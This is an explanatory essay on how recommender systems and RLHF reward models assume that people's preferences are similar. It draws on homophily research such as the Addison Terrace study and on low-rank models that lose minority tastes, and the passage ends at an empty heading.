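# Similarity assumptions in preference models and what AI systems learn that people value

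## How AI systems learn preferences and where similarity is assumed

A preference model predicts which of several options a person or group would choose. Shops and streaming services use preference models to decide what to recommend. AI developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give answers that people like. In both cases, the developers know very little about what any one person thinks of most of the options, so they fill the gaps with what other people think. This relies on the similarity assumption, which is that a developer can infer one person's preferences from those of people who seem similar.

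Most of the ratings that people could give are missing from preference data. One public dataset from MovieLens, a film recommendation website, holds 32 million ratings by 200,948 users of 87,585 films, according to GroupLens' *ml 32m README*. That is about 159 films per person, or 0.18% of the possible ratings, and the dataset leaves out everyone who rated fewer than 20 films. The data behind *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) are sparser. They cover 1.1 million users and 198,771 items, with interactions recorded for 0.0042% of the possible user-item pairs, or roughly eight per user. For language models, complete data are impossible because a model can always write another answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers of these models have to generalise to answers that nobody has compared, to questions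 outside the training set, and to people who never took part.

Ratings and choices are also only a proxy for what people value. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate. For language models, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the usual training method: that people have a preference about the answers, that the comparison task captures it, and that combining the judgments of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The first two can fail however similar people are, because a person can lack a clear preference or misreport it. Combining judgments assumes that people are similar, and that assumption would need defending even if every recorded choice were sincere.

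### Predicting from a table of ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from other people's ratings. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) describe an early version they built for Usenet, a network of online discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the system arranged the scores in a mostly empty table with a column for each person and a row for each article.

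To predict how a reader called Ken would score an unread article, the program first computed the correlation between his past scores and each other reader's, from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in step). It then combined the other readers' scores for the new article, weighting each by that correlation. Ken had tended to agree with Meg and disagree with Lee. Meg liked the new article and Lee did not, so both scores raised Ken's predicted score. If nobody had rated an article, the program gave no prediction.

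A competing system by Maltz gave each article one score for everybody, so it could not allow for differences in taste. Resnick and colleagues conceded that it scaled better, because servers could exchange summaries instead of individual ratings.

### Training a language model on comparisons

Few people can write down in advance what makes a good answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Lambert (2025) describes the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from annotators, people they pay or ask to compare or rate answers. They use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a preference model that gives each answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well,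 usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to another answer z is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 2.1 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1.1, e^−1.1 is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the formula gives a 75% chance that the annotator picks the first. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same 75%, because the formula uses only the difference. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three in four annotators pick the first answer, the best-fitting difference for that pair alone is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

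The formula includes the two answers but not the person comparing them. As a result, the standard model implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, keeps the same formula and so the same assumption.

Training against the scores can then magnify a modest split. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × score difference), where developers choose β to set how strongly training pushes the model away from its starting point. A score difference of 1.1 triples the odds when β is 1 and multiplies them by more than 240 when β is 5.

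RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic reports in its system card for the language model Claude Opus 5 that it trains towards the values in a written constitution and still engages crowd workers for "preference selection".

Combining several people's judgments into one verdict requires an aggregation rule. Sometimes the rule is explicit. If three out of five annotators call an answer harmful, developers can record "harmful" or 60%. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) treats this as a choice that needs justification. The rule can also be implicit in how the reward model is fitted. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda score, the average chance that an answer is preferred to another answer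 drawn at random.

### One table, three assumptions

The similarity assumption has a weak, a stronger and a very strong form, and an invented example shows how they differ. In it, someone asks a chatbot whether to quit a job and move home to care for a sick mother. Five people rate four possible answers from 1 to 5, but Eva has not rated answer D.

| | A: keep the job | B: move home | C: list local care services | D: keep the job, pay a carer |
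|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cem | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Dora | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Eva | 2 | 4 | 4 | ? |

The weak form of the similarity assumption is the neighbour assumption, that **people who agreed before will agree again**. Dora's ratings are the closest to Eva's, so the simplest method copies Dora's rating and predicts 1. The GroupLens formula uses everyone's ratings, counting those of Ana, Ben and Cem as evidence in the opposite direction, and predicts about 1.5.

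Resnick and colleagues expected their rule to mislead sometimes. They cited Allen's earlier study of five people reading newswire articles, which found very small correlations between the readers. They also suspected that two people might agree about technical articles but disagree about jokes, so their program kept a separate table for each newsgroup. Even the weak form therefore needs to be limited by subject, since Dora's views on family duty may be a poor guide to Eva's taste in films.

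The **shared-pattern assumption** is that each person's ratings are a mixture of a few shared patterns. The table contains two patterns, Ana's and Dora's. Eva's three known ratings are exactly one quarter of Ana's plus three quarters of Dora's (for answer A, 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2). The same mixture gives a predicted rating of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 for answer D.

Mathematicians call this kind of table low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns are enough to rebuild it. Matrix factorisation, which describes each person and each item by a few learned numbers, depends on the same idea. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) justifies this assumption by citing a common belief that only a few factors shape a person's tastes. That is plausible for films but much less obvious for moral questions. The assumption is also stronger than the neighbour assumption, because it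 requires the same few patterns to describe everyone, whereas a neighbour method only requires somebody who resembles Eva. A person who fits none of the patterns is described by the nearest available mixture of them.

**Annotators are interchangeable, so disagreement is noise.** If this is true, Eva's own ratings are no more informative about her than anyone else's, and the best guess for her rating of D is the average of the other four people's ratings, which is 4. A Bradley–Terry reward model makes a similar prediction from comparisons. Three of the four people who rated both B and D prefer D, so a model fitted to that pair alone gives a 75% chance that any annotator, including Eva, prefers D. Yet Eva gave B a 4, and she gave A, which offers much the same advice as D, a 2.

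The table doesn't show which number is right, because Eva might have a reason for liking D that none of the others share. But whether a system predicts that Eva will like or dislike the answer depends on which assumption it uses.

Treating annotators as interchangeable is sometimes reasonable. Coyne argues that when annotators apply the company's own policy, there is a single target, so developers can often treat disagreement as statistical noise. The assumption also largely holds for questions of fact, where a majority of fairly reliable people is more likely to be right than one of them. It fails when the aim is to find out what a community thinks, because the spread of opinion is then what needs to be measured. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) collects earlier work that traces disagreement among annotators to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and differing values, as well as to error.

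Liu and colleagues describe several intermediate models that give each annotator a reliability number. These models let people differ in how consistently they follow the scores, but everyone still shares the same scores. Such a model could represent Dora as a careless annotator, but not as someone who thinks children should look after their parents.

### Why developers assume similarity at all

A program cannot fill the empty cell without some such assumption, because any rating from 1 to 5 is consistent with the ratings the five people have given. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009), a paper on reconstructing tables from a few entries, makes the general point that missing entries cannot be guessed without assuming something about the table. A program could instead use the content of the answers. A and D give similar advice, so it could predict a 2 for D from Eva's own rating of A. This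 works only because Eva has rated a relevant answer.

Suppose Eva had rated only C, which everybody gave a 4. She would be equally close to all the others, so there would be no way to tell which mixture of patterns to use, but the average of 4 would still be available. The less a person has told a system, the more its designers have to rely on the strongest assumption, and that average mostly reflects the majority. This does no harm to Ana, but it produces a wrong answer for somebody who agrees with Dora until enough data arrive to correct it.

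These assumptions all differ from homophily, the sociologists' term for the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other. A program can treat Dora and Eva as neighbours even if they have never met, and two close friends might rate the four answers in opposite ways. A company that guessed people's preferences from their lists of friends would need to assume both homophily and that friends are alike in the particular preferences it wants to predict.

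### Pluralism, majorities and entrenchment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train AI systems to serve people whose values differ, without averaging the differences away. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines it as treating disagreement as part of the target. Its three versions go back to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An "Overton" pluralist model, asked about the sick mother, would set out the cases for staying in the job and for moving home. A steerable model would reason faithfully from family duty when a user asked it to. A distributional model, asked many times, would favour staying about three times in five, matching the share of people in the table who favour it.

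Personalisation is a separate goal, since a system can predict one user well and still misrepresent the range of views in a population. A model can also get the overall rate right while getting each group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%.

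Majority values are the preferences that more than half of a stated population holds. The choice of population matters because most annotators can hold a preference that only a minority of users share. In-group values are preferences common among people who resemble or associate with one another, and less common outside that group. A company that hired all its annotators from one profession in one city would be training on in-group values, whether or not most of its users shared them.

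A system entrenches values when it makes them more dominant, or harder to dislodge, than they would have been without it. Correctly estimating that 60% of people hold a view does not entrench it, but a model may well do so by treating everyone as holding that view, giving everyone answers to match and then learning from their reactions. Resnick and colleagues anticipated a small case of this in 1994. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, others open it and mark it down. But if the first few rate it badly, the people who would have liked it may never open it, so they never add the ratings that would have corrected the score.

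## What studies of friendship show about similarity

When a recommender system has no ratings from a new user, developers sometimes fill the gap with the tastes of that user's friends. *Networked Tastes* (Moscati, Xu and Schedl, 2026) points out that developers rarely state the assumption behind this, that friends like the same things. Since the 1920s, sociologists have measured how alike friends are, but they know much more about similarity in race, age and schooling than about similarity in values.

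### The Pittsburgh housing study

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship. Their best-known evidence came from Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh where about half the residents were Black and half were white. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) and *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) later reconstructed the study from Merton's papers.

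In the late 1940s, researchers from Columbia University interviewed one member of almost every household at Addison Terrace, asking more than 100 questions over about four hours. Residents named their three closest friends. They also said whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the two groups got along at Addison Terrace.

Lazarsfeld and Merton used the answers to those last two questions to sort residents into three types. "Liberals" supported mixed housing and thought it was working. "Illiberals" opposed it and thought it was failing. "Ambivalent" residents opposed it but conceded that people at Addison Terrace got along. Lazarsfeld and Merton had no category for residents who supported mixed housing but thought it was failing.

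Of the Black residents, 88% were liberal. Lazarsfeld and Merton left all the Black residents out of the analysis, explaining in a footnote that too few of them were illiberal or ambivalent to allow a comparison. The published finding is therefore about white residents only. Kurgan and colleagues give these figures:

| Type | Share of white residents | Share of liberals' friendships | Share of illiberals' friendships |
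|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 34% | 45% | 20% |
| Ambivalent | 45% | 34% | 56% |
| Illiberal | 21% | 20% | 24% |

Raw shares like these can mislead, because a large group supplies many of everybody's friends. A Black liberal who picked friends at random from the Black residents would have had 88% liberal friends without preferring liberals at all. A standard correction, which goes back to the sociologist James Coleman, is

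$$\frac{H - w}{1 - w}$$

where H is the share of a group's friendships that are with its own members, and w is the group's share of the population. The top line is the excess over chance, and the bottom line is the largest excess possible. The result is 1 if members befriend only each other and 0 if their friendships match random choice. It is negative if they befriend each other less often than that.

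Both groups score low: white liberals score (0.45 − 0.34)/0.66, or about 0.17, and illiberals score (0.24 − 0.21)/0.79, or about 0.04. Guessing that a liberal's friend was also a liberal would have been wrong 55% of the time, and the best guess for an illiberal's friend was "ambivalent".

The result for illiberals is based on only a few people. Albrecht and colleagues found in the archive that illiberals had 12 friendships with one another, compared with 9 expected by chance. Merton and his co-workers admitted in an unpublished report that such numbers were too small for reliable estimates. The two modern accounts also give different percentages. Albrecht and colleagues report that liberals chose other liberals 43% more often than expected and illiberals chose other illiberals 30% more often, while the shares in the table imply 32% and 14%. The larger figures would raise the Coleman scores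 to about 0.22 and 0.08, which are still low.

The study also covered only some of the residents' friendships. The researchers did not count spouses or other relatives as friends. More than half of the friends residents named lived somewhere else, so nobody had asked them about mixed housing. The researchers' tables mainly covered about 650 friendships, a third of the total, and three quarters of these were women's. The project's managers had also put Black and white families in separate buildings, except for one that they divided by floor, which limited who could easily become friends.

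Merton knew the pattern might be local. In 1948 or 1949 he had drafted a book on the project with Marie Jahoda and Patricia Salter West, who seem to have led the fieldwork. They wrote that homophily is "not a fixed tendency" and that it appears in circumstances that encourage parochialism. Kurgan and colleagues found this passage in an unpublished chapter. Even the 1954 essay called "do birds of a feather flock together?" a misleading question and, in a footnote, described homophily as a correlation between friends' attributes, not an explanation for that correlation.

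Jahoda and West reported in 1951 that white residents who had lived in mixed housing before had expected less racial conflict at Addison Terrace than those who had not. A survey of the residents without that experience, taken before they moved in, would have recorded a view that depended on their inexperience.

### Status, values and the supply of possible friends

Lazarsfeld and Merton distinguished two kinds of homophily. **Status homophily** is the tendency to form ties with people of the same race, age, religion, education or other social position. **Value homophily** is the tendency to form ties with people who share one's attitudes and beliefs. Someone can infer preferences from friendships only if friends tend to share values, or tend to share a status that predicts values.

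The evidence for status homophily is much stronger. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of studies and found it in marriage, friendship, work and who appears together in public. Race and ethnicity divided Americans' networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one national survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would have produced.

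McPherson and colleagues cite figures showing that 80% of Jewish marriages in the United States were to other Jews, who made up less than 2% of the population. That gives a Coleman score of about 0.8, compared with 0.17 for the white liberals of Addison Terrace in Pittsburgh. The comparison is rough because marriage is a closer tie than friendship, but it shows that shared opinions can have a much weaker effect than shared religion on whom people choose.

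McPherson and colleagues separate **baseline homophily**, the amount that follows from the make-up of the population, from **inbreeding homophily**, the amount beyond that. They warn against reading the Coleman score, which measures inbreeding homophily, as a measure of preference. People can have more friends of their own kind than the population would predict because their school, workplace or street is less mixed than the population. Among eight- and nine-year-olds in one study, 88% of friendships were with children in the same school year. That gives a very high score for age, which probably reflects school timetables more than a preference for friends of the same age.

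Value homophily is harder to establish. Adults tend to associate with people who share their politics, but McPherson and colleagues could not tell whether politics brought them together or whether religion, class and other correlated traits did. People also overestimate how much their friends agree with them, because friends often avoid subjects they disagree on. A survey that asks people what their friends think will therefore find more agreement than exists, and a company that studies only what friends say to each other in public might too.

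### Choice, opportunity and influence

Suppose Dora and Eva, from the example of the sick mother, are friends. A company knows that Dora thinks people should move home to care for their parents, and wants to know whether Eva agrees. How much the company can learn about Eva's view from Dora's depends on whether the friends are alike and, if so, why.

Dora and Eva may have chosen each other as friends because both put family first. In that case, Dora's views on family are good evidence of Eva's, but her views on subjects that played no part in the choice are not.

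They may have had the **opportunity** to meet because they work the same night shift at a hospital. Dora's view then helps predict Eva's only to the extent that hospital work attracts people with particular views about care, or gives them those views. If the company already knows where Eva works, the friendship may add no further information.

Dora may instead have **influenced** Eva by persuading her. Dora's view now predicts Eva's, but the two views are no longer independent evidence about what people value. If Dora has persuaded five friends, the company has recorded one person's opinion six times. The company's recommendations could also change Eva's preferences by changing what Dora reads and repeats.

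Friends may have similar preferences because one influenced the other, because something they already had in common led them to become friends, or because something in their shared surroundings, such as a canteen, affected them both. A snapshot of who is friends with whom, and what each of them prefers, looks the same in all three cases. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates the problem with two students, Pat and Lee, who had both recently been injured. The injuries led them to become friends and also changed their weight at about the same time, which makes it look as though one influenced the other.

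Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data generally cannot separate homophily, influence and the effect of a person's own traits without strong assumptions. They also showed that simple copying between friends can produce a substantial correlation between a lasting trait and a choice, even if the trait gives people no reason to make that choice. If people of one religion mostly befriend each other, and a few of them happen to start using a new phone, the phone may spread through that religion. A system that predicts preferences from demographics could then learn that the religion predicts a liking for the phone. Its predictions would be right for a while, but they could be badly wrong about a member who lives in another town.

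In the 1970s, researchers began to follow teenagers over time and found that friends resembled each other in schoolwork and marijuana use mainly because similar teenagers became friends, and less because friends influenced each other. McPherson and colleagues concluded that this kind of selection is almost certainly the stronger force for political views too. Shalizi and Thomas's result also weakens this conclusion, which holds only if the researchers had measured the traits that first drew the friends together.

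Choice and opportunity are easier to separate when the traits can't change through influence, or change too slowly to matter. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, used e-mail records from 30,396 students and staff at a large American university. They counted how many of six attributes each pair shared: gender, age, status at the university, academic field, years at the university and whether they came from the United States. They looked at which pairs began to exchange e-mails over the academic year.

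Each extra shared attribute multiplied the odds of a new tie by about 1.9, so the odds were nearly 50 times as high for a pair who matched on all six as for a pair who matched on none. These figures may overstate people's preference for similar others. When Kossinets and Watts compared only pairs who already belonged to the same group, the multiplier fell to 1.03, or almost no effect, and among pairs who had a contact in common it was 1.26. They counted two people as sharing a group if both had received at least 140 of the same mass e-mails in a semester.

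Common contacts mattered because of **triadic closure**, the tendency of two people who both know a third to become connected. About 60% of new ties formed this way. Since a person's contacts tend to be similar to that person, so do the contacts' contacts, so most of the people available to meet are similar before anyone makes a choice.

People may still have chosen similar others at an earlier stage, when they joined groups. Among pairs who shared no group in the autumn, each additional shared attribute multiplied the odds that they would share a group in the spring by 2.6. Kossinets and Watts could not tell whether people joined groups in order to meet others like themselves. They suggested that a weak preference for similar people could produce strong homophily over many rounds of joining groups and meeting friends of friends, but they did not test this. Their data did not include race,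 income or opinions, so their results explain how people of similar status meet but not how often those people agree.

### What friends reveal about taste in music

Moscati and colleagues tested whether social ties predict preferences, as a recommender that uses those ties needs them to. They studied 17,680 users of Last.fm, a website that records what people listen to and lets them follow each other. They took each user's 50 most-played artists and compared the lists of connected and unconnected pairs of users.

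Moscati and colleagues measured overlap as the number of artists on both users' lists divided by the number on either list. The average overlap was 0.07 for directly connected users and 0.02 for random pairs. For two full lists of 50, that means about 6.5 artists in common for connected users and about two for random pairs. (The paper gives 3.5 for connected users, but it gets this by multiplying 0.07 by 50, which is incorrect for this measure.) Connected users shared about three times as many favourite artists as random pairs did, but more than 40 of the 50 artists on each list were not on the other.

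Connected users had more in common in the style of music they liked. Moscati and colleagues clustered artists by the genres listeners had assigned to them, then compared how each user's listening was spread across the clusters. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions), connected users averaged 0.45 and random pairs 0.21. Both kinds of similarity dropped sharply as users got further apart in the network, down to the average for random pairs.

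Whether friends have similar tastes therefore depends on how finely one measures taste. A system might infer from a follower's listening that someone likes punk, but that listening is a poor guide to which punk bands the person likes. The same could easily be true of values. Two friends might both care about family and still disagree about whether to leave a job to care for a sick mother.

Users with unusual tastes resembled their contacts in the network more than they resembled the average listener, while the opposite was true of users with mainstream tastes. This is partly a matter of definition, because a mainstream user is someone who resembles the average. Still, it suggests that for unusual listeners, contacts could be a better substitute for missing ratings than the overall average.

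Adding data on users' social ties helped one music recommender very little. Moscati and colleagues trained versions of it on listening data alone, on listening data plus social ties, on listening data plus links between artists and genres, and on all three. They scored each version on whether artists the user had played came near the top of a list of five, with 1 as a perfect score. Across all users, adding social ties changed the score from 0.1329 to 0.1326. For users with unusual tastes, social ties raised it from 0.118 to 0.121, but genre links raised it more, to 0.124. The standard errors for these users were about 0.005, so even the larger gain could be chance.

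The study has limits beyond its small effects. The average user followed fewer than two others in the dataset, and only 55% of the ties were mutual, so many of these "friends" may have been strangers followed for their playlists. Because the network was a single snapshot, Moscati and colleagues could not tell whether people followed users who shared their tastes or picked up tastes from the users they followed. Closer friends might be more or less alike. But in the system they tested, more information about the music was at least as useful as data on who followed whom.

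### Do networks produce the segregation they assume?

The media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who worked on both studies of Merton's archive, argues that researchers observed a pattern in segregated housing and network scientists then turned it into a general rule that similarity breeds connection. In Chun's account, platforms use this rule to decide which people and posts to show their users, the users connect with whoever they are shown, and the resulting data seem to confirm the rule. In an interview for The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks*, Chun said that such networks "put in place the future they predict" and that homophily "naturalizes racism" by presenting the effects of discrimination as a matter of whom people like.

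In 1948 Merton coined the term **self-fulfilling prophecy** for this kind of loop, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Addison Terrace was one of his examples of how institutions can break the loop. Many white residents had expected racial conflict, but after living there 78% of them said the two groups got along. If the housing authority had built separate projects because of that expectation, nobody would have found out that it was mistaken.

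The historical part of Chun's argument is well supported. The archive confirms that the analysis left out Black residents, that the numbers were tiny and that later users of the concept dropped the original qualifications. These flaws don't show that homophily is an artefact of one study, because McPherson and colleagues cite evidence of it from studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s, long before the word existed, and from national surveys in the 1980s.

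The charge that network science explains segregation by personal affection is only partly fair. Albrecht and colleagues accuse the 2001 review of attributing racial divides to personal choice, but McPherson and colleagues wrote that they had focused "overwhelmingly on the structural sources of homophily", such as neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces, because these usually proved stronger than choice. Chun's criticism is stronger when applied to the neighbourhoods themselves, because saying that they cause homophily doesn't explain what made them homogeneous. In Pittsburgh, according to Albrecht and colleagues, zoning laws made it almost impossible for Black residents to rent or buy good homes in most of the city, so a Coleman score for race calculated there would mostly measure the effect of those laws.

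These works offer little evidence that platforms built on homophily make people more segregated. Kurgan and colleagues simulated networks with different levels of "tolerance", meaning how readily a network formed links between people with different values. Networks with low tolerance became segregated even when they started out mixed, and triadic closure reinforced whatever pattern was already there. This shows that a site which suggests friends of friends could entrench existing divisions, but not that Facebook has done so. Kurgan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how Facebook's algorithms work.

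Kossinets and Watts use real data to show that triadic closure is powerful, but also that it happens without any algorithm suggesting whom to e-mail. They also mention forces that limit it, such as the small number of ties that people keep forming with distant parts of the network. To find out how much a platform adds to this effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and do not receive its suggestions.

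The weaker claim that homophily depends on circumstances, which Merton made in his unpublished chapter, has better support. Smith, McPherson and Smith-Lovin found that more people now know someone of another race or religion, in line with changes in the population, and that gender homophily has fallen as men's and women's roles have become more alike. A system trained on data from earlier decades would have underestimated how common ties across race, religion and gender became.

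Reviewers have not challenged Chun on causation. Beer (2021), in *Book Review*, discusses *Discriminating Data*, Chun's book-length version of the argument. He treats the idea that predictions help produce their own outcomes as an established position in his field. His only real doubt is about how the book's separate theory of political power fits with the rest.

Chun's account also conflates recommending from social ties with recommending from ratings, which a recommender can do separately. A site that suggests friends of friends as new contacts relies on social ties and could plausibly increase homophily. Collaborative filtering needs only ratings. Resnick and colleagues anticipated a loop in which low early scores put off the readers who could correct them. That loop is also a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it would happen even if no two readers had a friend in common.

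## How collaborative filtering treats people with unusual tastes

Collaborative filtering finds similar people by comparing ratings, so it can help someone whose friends don't share their tastes. How well it works depends on how many users have similar tastes to that person and on how the algorithm combines their ratings. The two classic algorithms, weighted averaging and matrix factorisation, fail people with unusual tastes in different ways.

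### Averaging over similar people

The formula behind the 1994 GroupLens predictions is

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,(r_{vi} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

Here u is the person, i is the item, r̄ is someone's average rating, and w is the correlation between the past ratings of u and another person v. The sums run over everyone else who has rated the item. The program starts from u's average, because some people give high scores to everything. It then adds a weighted average of how far the others' ratings of the item were above or below their own averages.

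In the example of the sick mother, Eva's average rating for answers A, B and C is 3.33. Dora's correlation with Eva is 0.97, and she rated D 2.33 points below her average for the other three answers. Ana, Ben and Cem each have a correlation of −0.69 with Eva and rated D 1.67 points above their averages. The average of these differences, weighted by correlation, is −1.88, so the formula predicts that Eva would rate D about 1.5 (3.33 − 1.88).

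Dividing by the total weight causes a problem for people whose tastes resemble nobody else's. Suppose a reader's correlation with every other reader is only 0.05, and the others all rated an article two points above their own averages. The formula predicts that this reader will also rate it two points above their average, just as it would if the correlations were 0.95. The reader is shown whatever the others liked, with no indication that the prediction is little better than a guess.

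Many later versions use only the most similar people. This stops a large group from outvoting a few close neighbours, but enough of those neighbours must have rated the item. Resnick and colleagues had already learned from a pilot test of an earlier system at a Schlumberger research laboratory that seven people might be too few to get the full benefit. Seven people who share a rare taste could have the same problem on a site with a million users.

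### Matrix factorisation

Between 2006 and 2009, the Netflix Prize offered $1 million to anyone who could predict film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, partly credit the contest with making rating prediction a common research goal. Matrix factorisation was one of the contest's most successful methods. Entries were scored by their average error over all the held-back ratings, so a small improvement for the many viewers with common tastes could help an entry more than a large improvement for a few viewers with unusual tastes.

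To use matrix factorisation, an analyst chooses a number of patterns, K. The program gives each person K numbers, θ, and each item K numbers, β, and predicts a rating by multiplying them in pairs and adding up the results:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \theta_{u1}\beta_{i1} + \theta_{u2}\beta_{i2} + \dots + \theta_{uK}\beta_{iK}$$

The program typically starts with arbitrary numbers and compares its predictions with the known ratings. It keeps adjusting the numbers to reduce the squared errors until the errors stop falling, then uses the same formula to fill the empty cells. With K = 2, Eva's numbers could be ¼ and ¾ and answer D's could be 5 and 1. The prediction is then ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2, which matches the one from the shared-pattern assumption. Later systems reuse this method to personalise reward models and to choose which Community Notes X shows on posts.

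Matrix factorisation fits everyone at once, unlike the neighbour method. If K, the number of patterns, is small, the program has to use those patterns where they reduce the total error most, which is usually on large groups.

### How a low-rank model loses a minority

Suppose nine people use a site with three items, A, B and C. Six of them like only A and B, and the other three like only C. In the table, 1 means the person likes the item and 0 means they have no interest in it.

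| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table contains two patterns, one for each group. A pattern's **singular value** measures its strength. In this simple case, it is the square root of the number of likes in the group's block. The six people have 12 likes in total, so their pattern has a singular value of √12, or about 3.46. The three people have three likes in total, so theirs is √3, or about 1.73.

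A model with only one pattern keeps the stronger of the two because that minimizes total squared error. It reproduces all 12 majority likes exactly and predicts 0 for every item for the three people in the minority, who like C. The total error is 3, compared with 12 if the model kept the minority's pattern. Since every item is tied for these three people, a system that breaks ties by popularity will recommend A or B to them.

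If more people who like only C join the site, the two patterns tie when that group reaches 12. At 13, √13 exceeds √12, so the model keeps C and drops A and B. The six original users then get nothing they like because the other group grew, even though each of them has expressed the same preferences as clearly as before.

A group's size alone doesn't determine whether it wins. If the group that likes C has seven to eleven members, it outnumbers the other six people but still loses, because each of those six likes two items. People who use a site lightly, or who find little on it that they want, can therefore lose to a smaller group that has left more data.

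The example treats a blank as a lack of interest, as systems that learn from clicks or plays often do. A one-pattern model that used only the 15 recorded likes could predict a 1 in every cell. That would fit those likes perfectly, but it would not rank C above the other items for the people who like it. A model with two patterns could reproduce the whole table, which would solve the problem in this example.

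In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove a more general version of this result. In their model, the majority likes only popular items, the minority likes only niche items, and everyone rates honestly. The system drops every pattern whose singular value is below a cutoff, which represents the limit on how much it can learn about its users. If the cutoff is above the singular value of the minority's strongest pattern and below that of the majority's weakest, every majority user gets their favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that does not interest them at all. In the table of nine people, any cutoff between 1.73 and 3.46 has this effect.

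Fedorova and colleagues prove similar results for groups whose tastes overlap, since two groups with nothing in common are rare in practice. They also show that if a system has seen only some of the ratings, and none from a minority user liking a niche item, one of the simplest (lowest-rank) ways to complete the table is to predict that nobody likes any niche item. In some cases, this can happen with as few as two of 100 ratings missing. Other completions can have equally low rank, so a system might avoid this prediction by luck.

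### Repairing the recommendations from outside the group

Some users try to correct recommendations themselves. On TikTok, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, because they believe the algorithm suppresses these authors. When Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw.

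Fedorova and colleagues prove that such campaigns can work for a niche item whose fans like nothing else. Some majority users agree to rate the item highly enough to lift its pattern above the cutoff, but lower than their own favourites, so that the system doesn't start recommending it to them. Under these and some further conditions, the item's fans get what they want and no majority user loses anything. Minority users who like other niche items still get poor recommendations.

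The table of nine people shows how a campaign can succeed or backfire. Suppose the cutoff is 1.8, just above the minority's 1.73. If three of the six majority users rate C at 0.9, the weaker pattern's singular value rises to about 1.92, so the system keeps both patterns and everyone gets an item they like. If all six majority users do the same, the weaker singular value falls to about 1.42, because liking C looks like part of the same taste as liking A and B. The system then keeps only one pattern, which ranks C first for everyone, including the six majority users who don't want it.

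Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on real data from Goodreads, a website where readers list and review books. They fine-tuned a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers. For each reader, the model had to choose which two of four young-adult books from 2015 the reader had put on a shelf. It got at least one right 98.8% of the time, but random choices would do so 83% of the time.

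The model did much worse with ten less popular authors. When a reader had shelved a book by one of them and the wrong answers were by very popular authors, the model chose the shelved book in 47 of 149 cases (32%). Random choices would have included it half the time.

Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign by 80% of the readers whose right answers included one of the 30 most popular books. Each of these readers added a 2015 book by one of the ten authors to a shelf and interacted with at least one older book by any of the ten. After being retrained on the smallest version of this campaign, the model chose the less popular author's book in 145 of the 149 cases, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

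This shows that other people's data can determine whether a niche reader gets a good recommendation, but it doesn't directly test the theorem, because the recommender was a language model rather than a low-rank table. The campaign was also far larger than a real one is likely to be, and Fedorova and colleagues did not try it with fewer participants. Each author had only 10 to 26 test readers.

A successful campaign also makes the data a less accurate record of what people value. The minority gets better recommendations because majority users have recorded an interest they don't have, so a system that later used the same data to describe the majority's tastes would get them wrong.

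### Popularity bias inside the patterns

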